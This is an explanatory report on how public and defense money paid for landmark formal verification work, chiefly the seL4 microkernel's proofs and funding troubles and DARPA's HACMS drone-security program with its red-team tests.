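# Government and Defense Funding Behind Major Formal Verification Successes

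## What formal verification is and who can pay for it

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that software or hardware meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic code and control software for trains and aircraft, mostly where one error could kill people or let an attacker in. Nearly all other software ships without such a proof. Governments were early backers. *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, a paper from the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, says that several US agencies paid for research on formal methods (the wider family of techniques that includes verification) because computers were moving into spacecraft, flight control, secure communications and medical devices.

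### A function and its proof

Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles (2013), in *Proof of Programs with Frama-C*, give students a function that returns the absolute value of a whole number x. In plain notation it looks like this:

```
absolute(x):
    if x is 0 or more, return x
    otherwise, return -x
```

The specification has two clauses. If x is zero or more, the result equals x; if x is below zero, the result equals −x. The theorem is that for every x the computer can represent, the function's result satisfies both clauses.

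Logicians write such a theorem as {P} c {Q}, which means that if precondition P holds before program c runs, postcondition Q holds afterwards. Blanchard (2025), in *Deductive Proof using Frama-C*, warns that this form covers only runs that finish. A program that loops forever satisfies every postcondition, so termination needs a separate proof.

A tool breaks the theorem into pieces by following the program's branches. Each piece is a proof obligation, a statement that needs a proof before the whole function counts as verified. Here the two branches give "if x ≥ 0, then x = x" and "if x < 0, then −x = −x", which are trivial. But the exercise is in C, where an ordinary whole number typically occupies 32 bits and runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. This adds a third obligation, that if x < 0, then −x is at most 2,147,483,647. It is false only when x is −2,147,483,648, because −x is then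 one more than the largest number that fits.

Testing would probably miss this. A tester who tried −5, 0 and 12 would see three right answers, and an input drawn at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being the bad one. At a billion tests a second, a machine could try every input of this function in a few seconds, but a function of two such numbers would take more than 580 years. A proof covers all the inputs at once because it treats x as a symbol instead of picking a value. In the memoir *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Donaldson, who has spent about a decade on each approach, repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can reveal bugs but never establish that there are none. Donaldson is just as firm that automated testing found real bugs in programs of millions of lines, where formal methods struggled.

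The obvious fix is to add a precondition that excludes the bad input. Developers must then prove that no code that calls the function ever passes that number. Kosmatov and colleagues caution against changing a specification just to make a proof succeed. No tool can determine whether this change is legitimate, because that depends on what the function's users need.

Real programs also contain loops, and to verify a loop someone has to find an invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts, stays true after each pass, and is strong enough to imply the postcondition. One of Blanchard's examples finds the whole-number part of the square root of n by adding 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on until the total exceeds n. The proof depends on noticing that after k passes the total is always (k + 1)², a fact that isn't written anywhere in the program.

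### Interactive proof, correct-by-construction development and static analysis

No tool can correctly determine, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules this out, so every verification method has some limitation.

In interactive proof, a person writes the argument in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), PVS or Lean, and the assistant checks each step. A small trusted core does the checking in Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, but PVS users must trust much more code. Because the argument can be as intricate as the theorem requires, this method can establish the strongest guarantee, functional correctness, which means that the program does what its specification describes on every input. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an account of a DARPA program,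 ranks proof assistants highest in both strength of guarantee and human effort. By its estimate, people with doctoral-level training could at the time use these tools to verify programs of around 100,000 lines. A good deal of verification falls somewhat below proof assistants on these two scales, with automatic solvers handling routine proof obligations and people handling the rest.

In correct-by-construction development, engineers start from an abstract specification and turn it into code in steps, proving at each step that the more detailed version still behaves as the earlier one did. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes the usual form, design by refinement, as a series of state machines that ends in an executable program. For an absolute-value function, the first version might be just "the distance of x from zero", and the proof would fail at the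 step from ideal whole numbers to 32-bit ones. The guarantee can match that of interactive proof, but the team must commit to the method before writing any code. Fisher and colleagues conclude from verification projects generally that verifying finished software is harder than writing the program and its proof together. A buyer who asks for a proof late will therefore pay more.

Static analysis examines a program without running it, and a sound analyzer proves that certain kinds of error cannot occur. Spiwack (2013), in *Abstract interpretation as anti-refinement*, describes an analyzer as a program that tries to prove a theorem about other programs and may fail. For the absolute value function, it could track the range of each value. In the second branch x lies between −2,147,483,648 and −1, so −x lies between 1 and 2,147,483,648. The analyzer raises an alarm because 2,147,483,648 does not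 fit in a signed 32-bit integer. Nobody has to write a specification for this check, since the analyzer can extract such conditions from the source code, as *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* explains. This saves a great deal of labor, but an engineer must still investigate each alarm, including false ones raised when the rest of the program never passes in −2,147,483,648 but the analyzer cannot establish this. The analyzer would also accept a faulty version that returned x from both branches, because that version never overflows.

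### What a proof takes for granted

*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes an error that went unnoticed for two decades in a binary search program that Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested in a well-known book. Binary search is a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list. The program averaged two positions by adding them and halving the sum. The proof assumed that this always gives the average, but it fails when the sum exceeds the largest 32-bit integer, which can happen with lists of about a billion items.

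A specification can also omit an essential requirement. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified at secunet, a German company. In a prototype for secure remote login, an agent's code put two fields in the wrong order when deriving encryption keys. The code met every proof obligation because none concerned the order of the fields, but the first encrypted message failed when the program exchanged data with an independent implementation. Experienced professionals make such mistakes too. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports specification errors in an Amazon Web Services code library that the company's engineers had already verified, and at least one of the errors may have been there for several years.

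Even with the right specification, a proof relies on assumptions about the machine. seL4 is a verified microkernel, a very small operating-system core that isolates the programs running on it from one another. *What the Proofs Assume*, its list of assumptions, includes working hardware, a few hundred lines of hand-written assembly code and the code that starts the system. The developers regard the list as a gain because a reviewer can study a few short items instead of many thousands of lines of code. They concede that no proof covers a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory.

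### The cost comes first

Formal verification requires expert labor before it brings any benefit. Fisher and colleagues list seven verified systems, most of them research prototypes, that took from half a person-year to 13 person-years to develop (a person-year is one person working for a year). They also cite a 2006 estimate that fewer than 5,000 people in the world were expert in formal methods. The labor may grow faster than the size of the problem. Donaldson points to an empirical study suggesting that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves.

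A verified system needs funding for as long as anyone keeps changing it. In their 1979 critique of formal verification, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that real programs keep changing, and they saw no reason why a modified program should be easier to verify than the original. Later experience gives them some support. Donaldson notes that adding one feature to seL4 took around a person-year of re-verification. Tools that rely on automatic solvers spare people much of the proof writing, but they are fragile too, and engineers at Amazon Web Services have seen small, apparently unrelated edits stop previously verified code from verifying.

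DARPA, which has invested in these tools and has an interest in defending them, argues that better security and shorter development make up for the upfront cost. Firms would need little persuading if they collected those gains themselves, but Fisher and colleagues give two reasons why they often don't. They can lose customers by releasing late in markets where being early matters, and society has not traditionally held software makers responsible for the damage their errors cause, so much of the benefit of a proof goes to others. According to *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), developers still rely on tests and code review for most of the code they ship because these provide more assurance for the money. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that verification is confined to a narrow set of high-stakes components: kernels, compilers,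 cryptography, and access-control systems.

AI is now reducing the human effort that formal verification takes. In AI-assisted verification, a model writes proofs about ordinary software and a conventional checker accepts or rejects them, so a wrong proof only wastes time. Philipp estimates that this cuts human effort by a factor of 20 to 40. That figure comes from one comparison, of about six hours of supervision with about six weeks of work by a junior developer, and the proof established only that the code has no run-time errors, which is well short of functional correctness. Donaldson also dates a step change in formal proof to the models of late 2025. Both still want people to review the specification. Almost all the funding decisions behind the famous results came earlier, when funding a proof meant paying experts to write it.

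### Ways of paying

Funders have paid for verification in half a dozen ways, which differ mainly in how long the money lasts and who chooses the problem.

Block funding goes to an institution rather than to a project. Larrue, Guellec and Sgard, in a 2018 chapter for the OECD, describe it as general support, usually a yearly lump sum, that a university or public laboratory can spend as it sees fit. UKRI's *QR funding and the REF* explains that most of the institutional money British universities receive for research and knowledge exchange takes this form. Block funding helps verification because salaries continue between projects, so someone is still there to repair a proof. However, a whole laboratory can depend on one decision by its funder.

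An academic grant pays for a single research activity with a set scope, budget and end date, and applicants compete for it. Grants work well for producing new methods and training people, but poorly for upkeep. Donaldson adds that academic computer science undervalues building tools, which makes tool work a career risk. A multinational research consortium is a grant on a larger scale. A body such as the European Union pays universities, institutes and companies from several countries to work on one project, and the companies often cover part of their own costs. Industrial partners bring real problems to the project, but their shared obligations generally end with the contract.

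In a fixed-term mission program, the agency itself picks the target. It hires several teams, tests what they deliver at set dates, and closes the program after a few years, whether or not the work has found a lasting user.

In public procurement, a public body that needs a signaling system or an aircraft makes proof a condition of the purchase. The price then includes the cost of verification, and the supplier has a reason to keep its proof engineers as long as such orders continue. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would write such requirements into their calls. Contractors would then have to develop the skill and could reuse it on civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers.

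A company can also voluntarily pay for verification from its own budget because it expects the proof to earn or save more than it costs. It may stop whenever that expectation changes.

Projects usually combine several of these funding sources. For the work described in his memoir, Donaldson thanks a European Union project, a British fellowship, a larger British program grant, two Amazon research awards, Google, and ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research.

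### The claim under test

The claim is that the landmark results of formal verification needed patient public money, because markets rarely sustained the work.

The role of public money in formal verification depends on additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without that money. Counting public grants doesn't measure this, because many early results in any science, including verification, would have a public grant somewhere in their history. Larrue and colleagues report that companies carried out 69 percent of all research and development in OECD countries in 2016, but universities and public institutes did more than three-quarters of the basic research. Public funds supported 67 percent of academic research in universities and 92 percent of research in public institutes in 2015. The best evidence of additionality is what companies did when they had the chance to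 pay, and what happened to a proof after its public funding stopped.

The clearest evidence against the claim would be a proof as strong as the landmark ones that a company paid for from the start and kept maintaining because it was worth the money. Companies do pay for cheaper verification. Facebook built Infer, a static analyzer that checks each change to its apps in under ten minutes, but Fisher and colleagues rate the properties it proves as relatively weak, so it is weaker evidence against the claim than a company-funded proof of functional correctness would be. It would also count against the claim if commercial users took over the upkeep of a proof soon after the public money ended, since only the start would have needed a subsidy. The claim could also be wrong only about the funding being "patient", if short programs with hard deadlines produced the results that people use and long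 institutional support mostly produced papers.

Looking only at successes also understates what public bodies spent, because they funded a great deal of verification research that never reached a product. Donaldson, who worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015, recalls a fellow doctoral student telling him that nobody was ever going to use the stuff.

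## seL4: an Australian public laboratory and the loss of its funding

The seL4 microkernel began at NICTA, a research institute that the Australian government set up in the early 2000s to do computing research that might benefit the national economy. According to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014), the federal communications department and the Australian Research Council (ARC) funded the institute as a whole. NICTA's researchers could therefore start on a verified kernel without first finding a customer for it.

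The project started in 2004, when two kernel designers, Gernot Heiser and Kevin Elphinstone, began working with Gerwin Klein, a specialist in machine-checked proof. They wanted a complete proof and, according to the seL4 Foundation's *History*, a kernel at most 10 percent slower than the fastest of its kind. A market for fast kernels without proofs already existed. Heiser (2009) reported in *8,700 LoC 1 Microkernel 0 Bugs* that Open Kernel Labs, a company spun out of NICTA in 2006, had an earlier relative of seL4 in more than 300 million devices by 2009. Its customers were content without a proof, so they probably would not have paid for five years of work on one.

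### What the team had proved by 2009

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The highest level, an abstract specification, states what each operation does but not how the kernel does it. The middle level is a detailed design, which a tool translated into the Isabelle proof assistant from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The lowest level is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed. The proof links the levels by refinement, which means that each lower level can do only what the level above it allows.

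One example is the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next. Its abstract specification allows it to pick any thread (a single running strand of a program) that is ready to run, or else to idle. The design has to pick a particular thread by a definite rule. Proving that this choice is always permitted requires facts such as "every thread on the ready list really is ready", and a proof that no kernel operation ever breaks them. These facts are invariants, like those for loops but covering the whole kernel. Invariants took about 80 percent of the effort in the step from specification to design.

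On July 29, 2009, the team removed the last "sorry", the word Isabelle users write to mark a theorem they have not yet proved. The finished proof was 200,000 lines long, about 23 for every line of C. It covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, all but the start-up code, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest, and verification found another 144.

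If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never overflows a buffer, follows a null pointer or gets stuck in an endless loop. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, adds that this doesn't make the kernel secure in general, because someone first has to define what "secure" means.

The team also met its speed target. Passing a short message between programs took seL4 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a kernel from Open Kernel Labs. But the seL4 figure came from an optimized path through the code that the team had not yet verified. When they verified it, they found a few defects in rare cases, and fixing them raised the count to 259 cycles. Further tuning reduced it to 227, about 10 percent more than the Open Kernel Labs kernel. According to the seL4 Foundation, seL4 eventually became faster than the other kernels in its family.

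### The later proofs and who paid for them

The team turned next to security. Integrity means that a program cannot change data it has no authority to change, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn data it has no authority to read. Because the 2009 theorem ties the C code to the specification, the team could prove integrity for the much simpler specification and have the result apply to the code without extra work. The proof took 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving integrity directly for the code would have taken about ten times as much effort.

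Confidentiality was harder because it does not carry over in the same way. If a specification leaves a choice open, code can satisfy the specification and still leak a secret by basing the choice on it. The team spent 18.5 person-months removing such choices from the specification and updating the proofs, and another 20.4 on the confidentiality proofs. Two more person-years went into showing that the machine code does what the C code does, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

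All of this concerned 32-bit Arm processors. The funders changed once the proofs moved to other processors. The dates up to 2021 come from *The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022).

| Proof | Finished | Main funder |
|---|---|---|
| C code meets specification, 32-bit Arm | July 2009 | NICTA |
| Integrity, 32-bit Arm | August 2011 | NICTA |
| Confidentiality, 32-bit Arm | May 2013 | NICTA |
| Machine code matches C code, 32-bit Arm | June 2013 | NICTA |
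| C code meets specification, 64-bit x86 | July 2018 | DARPA, at least at the start |
| Machine code matches C code, 64-bit RISC-V | May 2021 | HENSOLDT Cyber |
| Integrity and confidentiality, 64-bit RISC-V | July and December 2021 | ARC |
| C code meets specification, 64-bit Arm | by 2025 | UK National Cyber Security Centre |

The x86 entry needs the qualification because the work began during HACMS, a DARPA program that ended more than a year before the proof was finished. For the RISC-V entries, Trustworthy Systems' *News* (2021) credits the machine-code proof to the Munich company HENSOLDT Cyber and the integrity proof to an ARC grant. Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2021) reports the confidentiality proof that followed.

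HENSOLDT was building products on seL4 and paid for a proof as strong as any in the table. This is some evidence against the claim that such proofs need public funding, but the work extended an existing result to a new processor, using a specification, method and tools that NICTA had already paid for.

### Effort and cost

The 2009 result is usually said to have taken about 25 person-years, including the kernel's design and code. For 8,700 lines of C, that is roughly 350 lines per person-year. The team thought it could repeat the work in under 10 person-years, or more than 870 lines per person-year. Writing the kernel without the proof took only 2.2 person-years, or about 4,000 lines per person-year.

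Klein and colleagues later lowered the total to 22.7 person-years, and a team member on the seL4 mailing list recommended their paper as the authoritative source. The older figure is probably higher in part because, as Klein explains, it includes exploratory work and models that the team never used in the final proof. Of the 22.7 person-years, 2.2 went into the kernel, about 11.5 into the models and proofs specific to it, and 9 into general tools and libraries. A repeat would take much less effort, mainly because of these tools, and the 2014 estimate for a new kernel with its proof is 8 person-years. A customer for one kernel would have had less reason to fund the tools than any other part of the work, since much of their value goes to the next project.

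The published dollar figures look inconsistent. Multiplying each cost per line by 8,700 lines and dividing by the person-years it covers gives the implied cost per person-year.

| Source | Published figure | What it includes | Implied price of a person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | $362 a line | 22.7 person-years: kernel, tools and proof | $139,000 |
| Klein and colleagues | $127 a line | 8 person-years: a repeat for a new kernel | $138,000 |
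| Klein | about $700 a line | 25 person-years: everything, with unused models | $244,000 |
| Klein | under $350 a line | 12 person-years: verification of this kernel only | up to $254,000 |
| Klein | about $230 a line | 8 to 10 person-years: a repeat | $200,000 to $250,000 |
| Heiser | $6 million in all | 25 person-years | $240,000 |

The $6 million and $700-a-line figures are therefore the same estimate. The estimate of $362 a line, about $3.1 million in all, covers nearly as much work at a much lower price for labor. The higher estimate may include overheads such as buildings and management, while the lower one includes little more than salaries, but that is a guess.

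Heiser added to the confusion in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on his blog under the name microkerneldude. He put the cost at under $400 a line and said this excluded one-off spending on tools, but the paper he was summarizing includes that spending. Without it, the figure would be about $220.

In 2009 Heiser compared his $6 million cost figure with $87 million for a conventional high-level security certification under the Common Criteria, an international rating scheme, but the group later estimated the cost of that certification at $8.7 million.

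The proofs also take work to maintain. Klein and colleagues found that small optimizations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify, and the fast message route took five person-months. They leave some faster code unverified because the gain doesn't justify the work. Maintenance also grows as seL4 spreads. Proofcraft, a company founded in 2021 by the leaders of the proof, points out that any change to the kernel means repairing the proofs for every verified configuration, which is each combination of processor and options that has its own proof.

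### From NICTA to Data61

The federal government withdrew NICTA's funding, and in 2015 the institute merged with the computing divisions of CSIRO, the national science agency, to form a unit called Data61. The seL4 group, by then named Trustworthy Systems, became part of Data61. Heiser says in *The seL4 Foundation* that DARPA and industry paid for most of its work there. The group therefore depended largely on contracts, with gaps between them, even though it was part of a public agency.

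Most public information about the next six years comes from Heiser. He founded the group and chairs the seL4 Foundation, so he is an interested party, though he says documents and witnesses support his account. In *A Story of Betrayal* (microkerneldude, 2022), he writes that the group had saved reserves to carry it past the end of HACMS in early 2017, and that Data61's managers took them. Contract money had paid for many fixed-term jobs, which made the group the easiest one to cut because managers only had to let the terms run out. The core team lost more than a quarter of its staff in about a year. A DARPA office director wrote to Data61 pleading with it not to defund the group.

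New contracts improved the group's situation from late 2017 until they too neared their end. By Heiser's account, Data61 then stopped paying for group members whom the University of New South Wales (UNSW) had hired on its behalf, and returned a year's worth of US Air Force money it had already accepted for research on information leaks through timing. The group also fell badly behind on an important outside contract. By his count, the core team shrank from 38 people in January 2020 to 26 a year later.

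In April 2020, while this was going on, the group and its partners launched the seL4 Foundation under the Linux Foundation, a large non-profit host for open-source projects. The founding members were Data61, UNSW and four companies. CSIRO (2020) presented it as a neutral body to fund and steer seL4 for the long term, and the acting director of Data61 called cyber security a core focus there.

### CSIRO's reasons and Heiser's reply

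Thirteen months later CSIRO dropped the group. Its members would move to AI projects or lose their jobs, according to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*. Less than two weeks earlier CSIRO had announced $100 million over four years for five growth areas, including AI, and that year's federal budget set aside $50 million for a national AI center inside Data61. The wider restructure put up to 70 jobs at risk, while CSIRO said it had recently created about 100 positions.

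A CSIRO spokesperson called formal methods a mature field that was "now well supported outside the organisation". The chief executive, Larry Marshall, gave more reasons to a Senate committee in June, Sadler reported in *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*. Because seL4 was mature and open source, Marshall found it hard to see how it could build an industry or bring a national benefit. He said CSIRO had concluded that a company based on seL4 was not feasible in Australia, and that CSIRO's priority was now AI. He also regretted that an early kernel had gone into two billion mobile devices for a one-off fee.

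Heiser answered in microkerneldude's *There’s more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021) that the kernel in those phones was an ancestor of seL4, and that his group had last used it in research in 2006. He agreed that seL4 was mature enough to use but denied that the research was finished, pointing to the group's work on timing leaks, which had won three best-paper awards. As evidence of national benefit, he cited the group's several startups and the Australian Army's use of communication devices that a Canberra company, Penten, had built with the technology. He thought the AI argument supported seL4 research instead, since makers of self-driving cars wanted seL4 to protect their AI systems from attack. In microkerneldude's *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021), he added that CSIRO had told unions it was leaving fields with failings such as a lack of market demand, but had told the press that this field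 had plenty of outside support.

Heiser has the better case on maturity. Even some years later, a status talk for the seL4 Foundation listed only 18 of the kernel's 32 configurations as verified. CSIRO's point about national benefit is stronger than he allows. Most of the adopters he names are foreign: Ghost Locomotion in California, and Li Auto, NIO and Horizon Robotics in China. Anyone can use an open-source proof for free, so an agency that must show a benefit to Australia can count only a small part of the total benefit. This also resolves much of the contradiction Heiser saw, because a technology can have strong support abroad but weak demand at home. A national laboratory might therefore stop funding it, although the world as a whole could still lose from that decision.

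### Six months of rescue money

Less than two weeks after the announcement, UNSW's computer science school provided enough money to keep the team going to the end of 2021. iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* also mentioned reports that Li Auto and A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, had shown interest in acquiring the team.

Heiser has called the episode a near-death experience for seL4. Many of his staff and students had job offers within days, and he believes the team would have broken up within weeks without UNSW. One partner ended a project worth several million dollars after paying most of the money. In January 2022 the team had 22 people, nine of them new. By Heiser's count, ten former members had moved to other organizations in the seL4 community and ten more had left the community.

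Before May 2021, the Foundation had struggled to grow beyond its first half-dozen members. Then, over about two months, companies that Heiser had never heard of joined, some of them already building seL4 into products, and membership revenue rose tenfold from a small base. Heiser thinks they realized that seL4 was under threat and that they would have to contribute if they wanted it to survive. CSIRO was therefore right that seL4 had outside users, but most of them had been using it for free while CSIRO and its contract partners funded the team.

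### Who pays in 2026

Other governments have replaced much of the Australian institutional money. In February 2022 Heiser presented six research projects and listed an unnamed government organization as a supporter of all six. That June, UNSW (2022) announced funding from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, to extend seL4 from embedded devices to more complex computer systems. The NCSC had joined the Foundation earlier that year, saying it wanted to support the kernel's long-term stability and was looking for ways to use it. According to Heiser, the British government was already using seL4.

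Britain's NCSC has also funded work that research grants rarely cover. Besides the correctness proof for 64-bit Arm, it supports Trustworthy Systems' *Verifying seL4 Microkit-based systems*, a project to verify a toolkit for building systems on the kernel. It also paid for a new website and new documentation, according to announcements in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. When Cyberagentur, a German federal agency for high-risk cybersecurity research, joined the Foundation, it was launching five projects on formally verified computing, two of which include improvements to seL4.

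Australian support continued through competitive grants. The ARC paid for the RISC-V security proofs and the research on timing leaks, although it gave the timing project only about two-thirds of what the researchers had requested. The group also has private funders. Google made a gift in December 2022, according to Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2022). In March 2026 the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, gave a grant toward extending the proofs from the kernel to a whole operating system, according to Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2026). The group now has about 50 staff and research students at UNSW.

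Funding for large extensions of the proof can still take years to arrive. A version of the kernel called MCS lets critical and less critical programs, such as a car's brake control and its entertainment system, share a processor without the less critical ones using up time that the others need. The first of its two refinement proofs was complete in January 2022. The seL4 Foundation paid Proofcraft to start the second, and a donation from XCalibyte, a Foundation member, paid for the next portion. The Foundation then appealed for further funding in *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*. Proofcraft finished the proof for RISC-V in 2026. Its second half had taken about four years, nearly as long as the entire original seL4 proof. Money was not the only reason, since the changes to the kernel were extensive, but the Foundation had long called the work a priority. DARPA's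 PROVERS program is now paying to transfer the proof to 64-bit Arm.

Code outside the proofs needs upkeep as well. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists control of devices' access to memory among the things no proof yet covers. Version 17 of seL4, announced in *seL4 News* in 2026, fixed security problems in unverified configurations and in unproved parts of verified ones. The AI company Anthropic had reported some of these problems.

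The Foundation runs on membership fees and sponsorship. It left the Linux Foundation for a new Swiss association around the end of 2025, mainly because members had to join and pay both foundations. In *seL4 Foundation Update*, the slides on that change, Andronick appeals to users to support software that they can have for free. Under the proposed fees, an ordinary member with 5,000 or more employees would pay 35,000 Swiss francs a year, about $43,000 at the time. At the labor rates used in the original cost estimates, that would pay for two to four months of one person's work on the proofs.

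## HACMS: how DARPA paid for and ran a verification program

A verified kernel is of little use by itself. In 2012 DARPA started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which paid researchers to build vehicles around verified software and professional attackers to break into them. HACMS, a clear example of a fixed-term mission program, ended in 2017 after about $100 million of funding.

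### How DARPA set up the program

Each DARPA program has one manager, who selects the teams and decides what they must demonstrate. Managers usually serve for three to five years, so they have a reason to want results quickly. HACMS began under Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who specializes in programming languages. By the time her account of the program came out in 2017, she was at Tufts University and her co-authors, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards, were at DARPA.

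Fisher and her colleagues explained the plan to possible bidders in February 2012. According to their slides, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), DARPA would judge each proposal on its own merits and might accept all, some or none. It ruled out grants and offered contracts and cooperative agreements, which give an agency more say over the work. Foreign teams could bid, subject to security and export rules, which mattered because the seL4 group was Australian. DARPA wanted at least the right to use new software for government purposes. Bidders with proprietary software had to explain how the program could still achieve transition, which means turning a research result into a product or service that someone else maintains.

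Under the technical plan, engineers would describe what the software must do, the safety and security policies it must obey and the hardware it would run on, and a tool called a synthesizer would produce both the code and its proof. Fisher had some grounds for hoping this would work. In her slides, she listed seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler from a French public institute, as existing results. She also quoted Gerwin Klein of the seL4 team, who expected later projects to go faster because they could reuse tools built for earlier ones.

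HACMS ran in three 18-month phases. At the end of each phase, the researchers delivered working vehicles to a Red Team, experts hired to test a system's security by attacking it. The Red Team checked whether each vehicle still did its job and how hard it was to break into. It also attacked the original vehicles at the start to give DARPA a baseline.

The vehicles came in pairs, one open and one restricted. The Air Team, for example, developed its methods on an open-source quadcopter drone that every researcher in the program could examine. Boeing's engineers then applied the methods to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that has room for two pilots but can fly without them. Researchers without ties to Boeing never needed access to the helicopter, so universities and foreign institutes could do much of the work. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) describes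 the other vehicles as an unmanned ground vehicle and an American-built car.

### Breaking and rebuilding the quadcopter

At the start, the Red Team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. It found significant vulnerabilities in all four vehicles, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2014), part of the agency's yearly budget request to Congress. Fisher and colleagues report that the attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The quadcopter had no security at all. Its maker had probably worried more about ensuring that someone could always control it than about keeping strangers out.

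The Air Team spent the first six months moving to a slightly more powerful processor and separating the autopilot from the details of the hardware, so that the same autopilot could run on either the old chip or the new one. Then they began replacing the old software piece by piece. The seL4 group supplied a small operating system called eChronos, and Galois, an American software company, designed two programming languages for writing much of the rest.

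The first language, Ivory, is deliberately limited so that programmers cannot write code that accesses memory out of bounds, and its compiler turns each program into C code with the same property. The team therefore got memory safety for everything they wrote in Ivory without a new proof for each program. They used it to rewrite the flight control software and the code that communicates with the ground station, among other parts. The second language, Tower, describes tasks that run at the same time and the connections between them. Its compiler generates the C code that links the tasks, along with a model of the system's design.

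Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, and the University of Minnesota built tools to reason about that model. In one of them, AGREE, engineers write a contract for each component that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs, and the tool checks that the contracts are compatible. For example, if the radio component guarantees that it passes on only authenticated messages, the flight controller can assume that its orders are authentic. Engineers can then prove a property of the whole aircraft without examining all its code at once.

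The team proved three properties of the rebuilt aircraft, which they named the SMACCMCopter: it is memory-safe, it drops every malformed or unauthenticated message, and any valid message that reaches it will eventually have its effect on the motors. The last property covers only messages that reach the aircraft because an enemy can still jam the radio.

The Air Team delivered the SMACCMCopter, an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), after 16 months. The Red Team again had six weeks and full access to the code and design documents, but this time it failed to break in. A security tester at DARPA said the aircraft was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

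The SMACCMCopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, roughly nine times as many as seL4. But the seL4 proof covers everything that the verified kernel code does, whereas the quadcopter proofs at this stage covered only memory safety and message handling, so they did not rule out a crash caused by faulty flight control. The new aircraft also did slightly less than the original, because the team had implemented only about 80 percent of the original's navigation between GPS waypoints.

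### The Little Bird tests

Designers can rarely replace all the software in a real aircraft, so in Phase 2 the researchers deliberately added an unverified component to the quadcopter. This was a camera application that ran on Linux and had low-level access to the camera and Wi-Fi hardware. They also split the work between a flight computer and a mission computer. The mission computer ran seL4, which kept Linux and the camera application in one partition and the security-critical code, including all communication with the ground, in another. Boeing configured the Little Bird similarly.

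The Red Team first tried to break in remotely, as before, and failed. DARPA also gave the attackers root access (full administrator control) inside the Linux partition, so they could run any code there as if they had already broken in. After six weeks they had found no way to escape the partition or disrupt the operation of either aircraft. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying. The attack destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

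The Little Bird flew with HACMS software 18 months earlier than planned. Its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled, which is some evidence that verified software can be fast enough for practical use.

Fisher and colleagues call the approach a "cyber-retrofit", comparing it to strengthening an old building against earthquakes by rebuilding its foundations. This may be the most useful idea to come out of HACMS, because the owner of an old system can verify a few essential parts and isolate the rest. Isolating software doesn't make it more reliable, though. If a reconnaissance drone's camera application fails, the drone will still return safely, but without any pictures. Someone also has to separate the essential code from everything else, which can be a large job when the original is a single block, as it was in the quadcopter.

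In Phase 3, Boeing's helicopter received two more pieces of software that the researchers had proved functionally correct. One was a geofence monitor, which overrides all other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area, and the other determined whether the helicopter was on the ground. Researchers also replaced part of its flight control with code generated from Ivory. The final demonstration tested two attacks, one using malware loaded by a maintenance worker and the other using malware already installed on a new camera. Neither could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

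### What the attackers could not try

HACMS assumed an attacker who knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code and design, but had no physical access to it. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because they can hit many vehicles at once over a wide area, while physical attacks on that scale take far more resources. This was a sensible choice for a research program, but it meant the Red Team was not allowed to act as an enemy who has recovered a crashed drone.

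HACMS also assumed that the hardware was correct. In January 2018, about a year after the program ended, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program read another's data even when the software has no bugs. On a vehicle with such a processor, malware in the Linux partition might be able to steal the key that authenticates the operator's commands. The vehicle would then accept the attacker's commands as genuine, even though every proof about its software would still be true. The same would happen if someone stole the key from the ground station.

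The comparison with the original quadcopter also does not isolate the effect of verification. An ordinary engineer could probably have stopped the first attack by adding authentication. Fisher and colleagues report no test of a quadcopter carefully rebuilt by conventional methods, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the proofs and how much from competent redesign. For the same reason, the phrase "the most secure UAV on the planet" was an expert's praise rather than a finding.

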